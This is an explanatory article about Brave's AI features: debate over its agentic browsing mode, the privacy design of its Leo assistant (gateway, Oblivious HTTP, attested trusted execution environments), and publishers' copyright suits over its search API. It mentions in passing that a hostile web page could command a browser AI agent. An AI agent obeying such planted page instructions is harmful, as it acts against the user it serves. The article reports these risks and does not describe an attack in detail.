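Some Brave users do not want the feature, however safe it is. On the Privacy Guides forum, in *AI browsing in Brave now available for early testing* (2025), one wrote that switching it off was not enough: "I don't even want the code that runs these features in the browser." Another asked Brave to put the feature in a separate application. Their best argument is that a browser handles people's most private business, so its maker should not add something it calls dangerous to do tasks people can do themselves. Others replied that the feature is off by default, and that people who are going to use an agent anyway are better off with a cautious one. The first critic conceded that a disabled feature did not tangibly affect them for now and called the objection a matter of principle.

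One person in the thread was considering switching to Vivaldi, a rival browser. Its chief executive, Jon von Tetzchner, had announced that August that Vivaldi would not use a language model to add a chatbot, a page summariser or a tool that suggests how to fill in forms until "more rigorous ways to do those things are available" (Vivaldi, 2025). He worried less about prompt injection than about assistants turning exploration into "inactive spectatorship", spreading misinformation and taking visitors away from the sites whose work they summarise.

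Vivaldi has no AI agent for a hostile page to command, so its users avoid that security risk but go without the help that Brave's testers want. Von Tetzchner said Vivaldi would use AI if it served users without harming privacy or the open web. Brave offers a paid version, Brave Origin, for people who want its tracker blocking without its assistant.

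## Private AI answers and the dispute over Brave's search index

Most questions people ask an assistant need no access to their accounts, but they can still be private. Brave's October 2026 post announcing new encryption for Leo, which a Windows forum reprinted as *Brave Browser AI Leo Gets End-to-end Encrypted Chat*, gave the example of someone asking late at night about a worrying lab result. In November 2025, Eich and Ali Shahin Shamsabadi, a senior privacy researcher at the company, had argued in Brave's *Verifiable Privacy and Transparency* that an assistant can answer such a question without its maker learning who asked it, and that users should be able to check this. They wanted to move from a "trust me bro" process to "trust but verify".

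### What happens to a question put to Leo

Suppose a user opens a letter from a debt collector and asks Leo to explain it. If the model runs in the cloud, the browser sends the question and the text of the letter to Brave's AI Gateway, a server whose code is public, which forwards them to the company that runs the model. The request reaches that company from Brave, so the company doesn't see the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

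Brave's gateway receives the user's IP address because it has to send the answer back. Brave promises not to log the address, keep chats or their context in the cloud, or train on conversations. TechRadar noted that Leo also works without an account.

These promises cover Brave's own conduct. If another company runs the chosen model, its computers normally have to read the question, and how long the company keeps it depends on its terms and its agreement with Brave. Hiding the user's IP address protects privacy less if the question contains the user's name.

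A user can avoid both companies by running a model on their own computer. NVIDIA's *Brave New World* describes doing this by connecting Leo to Ollama, a program that runs models locally. The question then need not leave the device, but a model small enough for a home computer usually gives weaker answers.

Blockworks wrote in its 2025 report on Eich's conference talk that Brave Search was helping Brave's AI business "by using that data to refine its LLM", which seems to conflict with the promise about training. The sentence is the reporter's, not a quotation from Eich, and it is unclear which data it means. Brave's promise concerns conversations with Leo and does not by itself cover searches, so refining a model with web pages from the search index would not break it. Using records of identifiable people's searches would contradict Brave's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment* (2025), in which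 the company told a federal court that it does not "even collect its users' personal data". The Blockworks sentence is too vague to show that Brave broke either commitment.

### The encryption announced in October 2026

On 15 October 2026, Brave introduced end-to-end encryption for Leo conversations with one model, GLM 5.3 Flash, which NEAR AI runs. The design uses Oblivious HTTP, which divides a request between two parties so that one knows where it came from and the other can decrypt it. It also uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read.

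Oblivious HTTP works only if the party that handles the sender's address is separate from the party that decrypts the request. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare’s OHTTP Gateway Refuses to Decrypt Requests That Arrive through Cloudflare* (2026), Cloudflare built its own decryption service to reject requests that came through its network, because it would otherwise hold both the sender's identity and the contents. In Leo, Brave handles the address and NEAR AI's hardware decrypts the request.

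Before a prompt leaves the browser, that hardware must produce an attestation, a signed report containing hashes of the model and code it has loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If the report passes the check, the browser encrypts the prompt so that only the attested environment can decrypt it. Brave's gateway forwards the encrypted prompt but cannot read it, and the model runs inside the protected area.

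| Model | What Brave's gateway could see | What the company running the model could see |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud model | Address and text | Text |
| First test with NEAR AI, November 2025 | Address and text | Neither, if the protection holds |
| GLM 5.3 Flash, since October 2026 | Address | Neither, if the protection holds |
| Model on the user's own computer | Neither | No outside company is involved |

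In the November 2025 test, Brave itself checked the attestation and showed the user a green label, so the user no longer had to trust NEAR AI but still had to trust Brave. The new version lets people outside Brave check too, which gives users evidence of what the machine is running rather than only a company's word about how it treats data. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that an auditor can compare the attested fingerprints with those of the published source code, and that public logs can later show what ran on a particular day.

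Eich and Shamsabadi overstated what attestation can do when they wrote that it could give "absolute assurance" that no one sees the user's data. An attestation identifies the code but does not show that the code is free of bugs. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) describes how a configuration mismatch triggered a bug in SGLang, the software serving the model, and exposed cached data across requests. Nothing links this incident to NEAR AI or Brave, but a trusted execution environment running software with such a bug could produce a valid attestation and still leak data.

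Companies that offer this protection can also fail to provide it. Miller reports that the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which distributes requests among providers, then disconnected three providers. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in trusted execution environments. Miller does not list NEAR AI among the three and calls the sample small.

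Leo users still have to trust the chipmakers. They also have to trust Brave, because it writes the browser that encrypts their prompts and its gateway still sees their IP addresses, which Brave promises not to log. All the other cloud models work as before.

The phrase "end-to-end" comes from messaging, where only the people in a conversation can read it. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) start from that expectation in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In Leo's version, one of the ends is a NEAR AI computer that has to decrypt the question to answer it. This gives weaker protection than an encrypted message between two people, but much stronger protection than an ordinary chatbot's privacy policy.

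### Why Brave wants its own index

A language model has little information about events after its training, so an assistant has to look them up. Leo has been able to use Brave Search for this since June 2024. Eich told the 2025 conference, "we found that the flipside of the browser coin is Search."

Brave's lawyers said in the 2025 complaint that Google has nearly 90% of the search market and Microsoft's Bing most of the rest, while Brave has less than 1%. DuckDuckGo and Yahoo take their results from Bing, which leaves Brave as the only other American company with its own large-scale search index. The lawyers argued that an AI company that gets its search results from Google or Microsoft therefore depends on a competitor with its own chatbot. They cited a 2023 report in The Verge that Microsoft had ordered rival chatbot makers to stop using Bing's data.

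There is also a privacy argument, since a search service that buys its results from Bing has to send the query to Microsoft. In January 2026, Brave (2026) advertised its Search API as the only one with "true Zero Data Retention" and contrasted it with competitors that "funnel queries to Google or Bing".

Brave bought the search company Tailcat in 2021 and built Brave Search from its technology. A program called a crawler automatically visits web pages and copies their content into the search index. Users can help the crawler find pages by joining the Web Discovery Project, which is off by default. Brave says it designed the project so that the company cannot tell who contributed what. Brave says the index has 40 billion pages, with more than 100 million updated every day, according to Sacra's *Brave's Growing Copyright Exposure*.

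Since May 2023, Brave has sold access to the index through its Search API. When someone asks a chatbot about this morning's news, the chatbot's software can query Brave and receive links, page details and short excerpts called snippets, which its model uses to write the answer. Brave said in February 2026 that it supplied most of the ten leading language models with live search data, and that some of them used no other index.

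### The newspapers' lawsuits

On 2 November 2026, The New York Times sued Brave in federal court in Manhattan. Three more newspapers, the Chicago Tribune, the Orlando Sentinel and New York's Daily News, brought their own suit hours later. The newspapers accuse Brave of copying their articles and selling them to AI companies without permission or payment. They argue that this could reduce the subscription, advertising and licensing income they rely on (Katz, 2026, *New York Times, Chicago Tribune Sue Brave Over AI Copyright Claims*).

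Stanciuc (2026), who read the three newspapers' complaint, reports in *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* that they bring five claims. They accuse Brave of infringing copyright directly, contributing to infringement by others, being liable for that infringement, getting around technical protections such as paywalls, and enriching itself unjustly under New York law. The Times makes its own copyright and circumvention claims. Both complaints name Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as Brave's customers. None of the five is a defendant, according to Bot Mutiny's *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel* (2026).

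The publishers also complain that Brave has never disclosed its crawler's name. Crawlers normally identify themselves, which lets websites block particular ones. Brave says on its help page that its crawler doesn't identify itself because some websites allow only Google's. It promises not to visit any page that Google's crawler is barred from visiting, and site owners can remove a page from Brave's index with a "noindex" instruction.

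Brave's reason is serious, since a new search engine cannot compete if large websites admit only Google. But the arrangement gives publishers no practical way to refuse Brave alone. Publishers that block Google's crawler lose most of their search traffic, and the general "noindex" instruction removes a page from Google too. In *Stop website being shown in Brave search*, on Brave's community forum, a user who claimed to represent a large publisher wanted "full discretion about which search engine indexes our content". Another user answered that anyone who wants to block Brave must also block Google. The same applies to small sites, many of which are probably in the index, as Manic (2026) points out in *Brave Sells Its Search Index To AI*.

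Brave did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the new suits. By 11 November, Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026) had summarised Brave's position as doing what every search engine does. Brave had already made that argument at length in its dispute with News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post.

### Brave's defence and the News Corp case

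News Corp sent Eich a letter on 27 February 2025 demanding that Brave stop using its articles and pay for past use. Brave sued first, asking a court to declare its conduct lawful. The two sides dropped that case in June to negotiate. The talks failed, and Brave sued again on 19 May 2026. News Corp answered in July with its own copyright claims, and Stempel (2026) reports that the company is seeking up to $150,000 per infringement.

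Brave relies on fair use, the rule in American law that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. Brave argued in 2025 that all four factors favour it. It said it copies articles to run a search engine, and News Corp does not run one. News articles are largely factual, it said, and copyright protects facts less than creative expression. It also said that its snippets are short and that the links beside them send readers to the publisher. Brave said it never indexes pages behind a paywall, which the newspapers now dispute.

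Brave told the court that each snippet has at most 300 characters, or about 50 words, and that a chatbot can receive up to five from one website. It claimed that a snippet averages less than 1% of a page. That may be true across the web, but a 300-character snippet is under 1% of a page only if the page has more than about 5,000 words. Five such snippets would make up about a quarter of a 1,000-word news article.

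News Corp's *Defendants’ Answer and Counterclaims* (2026) gives higher figures, alleging that before March 2025 each snippet for AI customers contained about 150 to 260 words and that Brave supplied up to five per search result. Its examples include about 215 words from a New York Post article and 120 from a Wall Street Journal article, which would fit within Brave's stated limit of five short snippets. News Corp also alleges that Brave once returned an entire New York Post article nearly word for word.

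The effect on the market is harder for Brave to explain. News Corp has sold AI companies such as OpenAI and Meta access to its archives and current articles, and argues that fewer companies will pay if they can get the text from Brave. Brave answers that a licence to train a model is a different product from a search made while a chatbot answers a question. That distinction is weaker if Brave also sold its data for training, and News Corp quotes Brave's premium terms as allowing customers to "[c]ache/store data to train AI models". Josep Pujol, Brave's chief of search, said in 2023 that the company was selling rights to the output of its API, "not rights to content, copyrighted or not". But the output contains passages from the articles, and Brave cannot grant rights to those passages unless it holds those rights itself.

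Brave's best argument is that every search engine has to copy pages to make them searchable, and if that required permission, only companies as rich as Google and Microsoft could afford to run one. News Corp says it has never objected to lawful search and is challenging only the sale of articles to AI companies. Yet it asks the court to order the destruction of any database or index that Brave cannot show is free of its articles. Brave uses the same index for both businesses, so a broad order could damage ordinary search too.

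As a narrower solution, Brave might be able to let every publisher choose to appear in Brave Search without having its content sold to AI companies, though the index would then be worth less to those companies. News Corp believes that Brave stopped crawling its websites in March 2025 and removed them from its results. If so, Brave can exclude a publisher by domain without revealing its crawler's name.

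### Searchers' privacy and other companies' chatbots

A copyright ruling for or against Brave would not show whether it keeps its privacy promises, because a search engine can infringe publishers' rights without recording anyone's searches. In its 2025 complaint, Brave said News Corp had "waged a war on privacy" by targeting a private search engine. A judgment that closed Brave Search would deprive people of a private option, but that does not give Brave the right to sell newspaper articles.

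The privacy Brave offers also depends on who sends the query. Brave promises people who use Brave Search directly that it does not collect their personal data. Brave told the court that its API lets a chatbot "step into the shoes of a Brave search engine user", but the person using the chatbot does not get the same protection. If that person asks about the symptoms of an illness, the chatbot's maker receives the question, probably with an account name and earlier conversations, and its software sends Brave a query. Brave sees the IP address of the maker's server instead of the person's, but even if Brave deletes the query immediately, the maker can keep the whole conversation under its own policy. In 2025 Brave listed Perplexity among the companies using its search, so Brave could receive a Perplexity user's question without a name while Perplexity still knew who had asked it.
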